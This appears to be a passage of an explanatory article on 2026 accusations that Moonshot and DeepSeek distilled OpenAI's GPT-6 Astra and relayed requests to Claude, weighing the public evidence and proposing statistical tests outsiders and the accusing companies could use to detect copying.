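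OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. It was not sure a single actor was behind all of it, and said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The number of requests therefore doesn't show how much reasoning anyone obtained, or whether any of it was used for training. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

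In July, before OpenAI's September post, Moonshot denied that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

Outside researchers have reported some evidence from the models' behaviour. One of them, Joachim Schaeffer, said in The Stack's *Stolen valor* that this behaviour was consistent with distillation but that "there's no proof".

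Tom's Hardware also describes a September report in which Anthropic accused Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If a service sends its customers' questions to another company's model and returns the replies, the service will share that model's errors even if its own model copied nothing. If the suspect's weights are public, an investigator can avoid this problem by downloading them and running the model independently.

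### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

The accusation became more specific on 28 October 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful released model, to train their latest models. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* names these as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash 1017. The Information cited unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters.

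People with direct knowledge could know things that account records and shared errors don't show, such as which answers went into the training text. But readers can't judge how much these people knew or whether they had reasons to mislead. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) describes the allegations as unverified by public technical evidence.

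The dates are consistent with the report but don't confirm it. OpenAI released Astra in early September, and DeepSeek launched its update on 17 October, about six weeks later. That is probably too short to build a large model from scratch, but long enough to train an existing one further on another model's answers.

### What outsiders could test

Moonshot's models offer a fairly direct test of the report. Kimi K3 was available in July, before OpenAI released Astra, so an investigator could use it as a control for Kimi K3.1 Pro by asking both models the same questions and counting how often each gave Astra's unusual answers.

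Suppose Astra's answers to 1,000 unrelated questions each have a background rate of 0.02. A model with no connection to Astra should match about 20 of them. A model that repeated 3% of Astra's answers should match about 49, and an unrelated model would reach that number less than once in ten million tries. But if the true background rate were 0.05, an unrelated model would also match about 50. Testing Kimi K3 would help reveal that the rate had been underestimated, because it should then match about 50 too.

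The newer model might also match Astra more often because it is more capable, or because it trained on web pages that contain Astra's answers. The investigator could test the first explanation by counting matches with the unusual answers of other leading models. If Kimi K3.1 Pro's matches with all of them had increased by the same amount, the result would be little evidence that it copied Astra in particular. It would be harder to rule out that the model learned Astra's answers from web pages.

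The accusing companies could run a better test, because they may have kept the exact answers they sent to the suspicious accounts. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a company could take one of those accounts' requests and generate 99 new answers with the same model and settings. It would then calculate the probability that the suspect model assigns to the original answer and to each new one. If the suspect model had never been trained on the original answer, that answer would have a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. Over hundreds of requests, even a slight tendency for the original answers to rank higher would be good evidence that the suspect model was trained on them.

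This test would connect the account records to the model's behaviour, and an independent examiner could repeat the calculation without seeing any customer's name or payment details. The test requires the suspect model's token probabilities, which anyone can calculate if the weights are public. It could miss copying if the developer rewrote the answers before training on them. OpenAI and Anthropic have not included a test of this kind in their public accusations.
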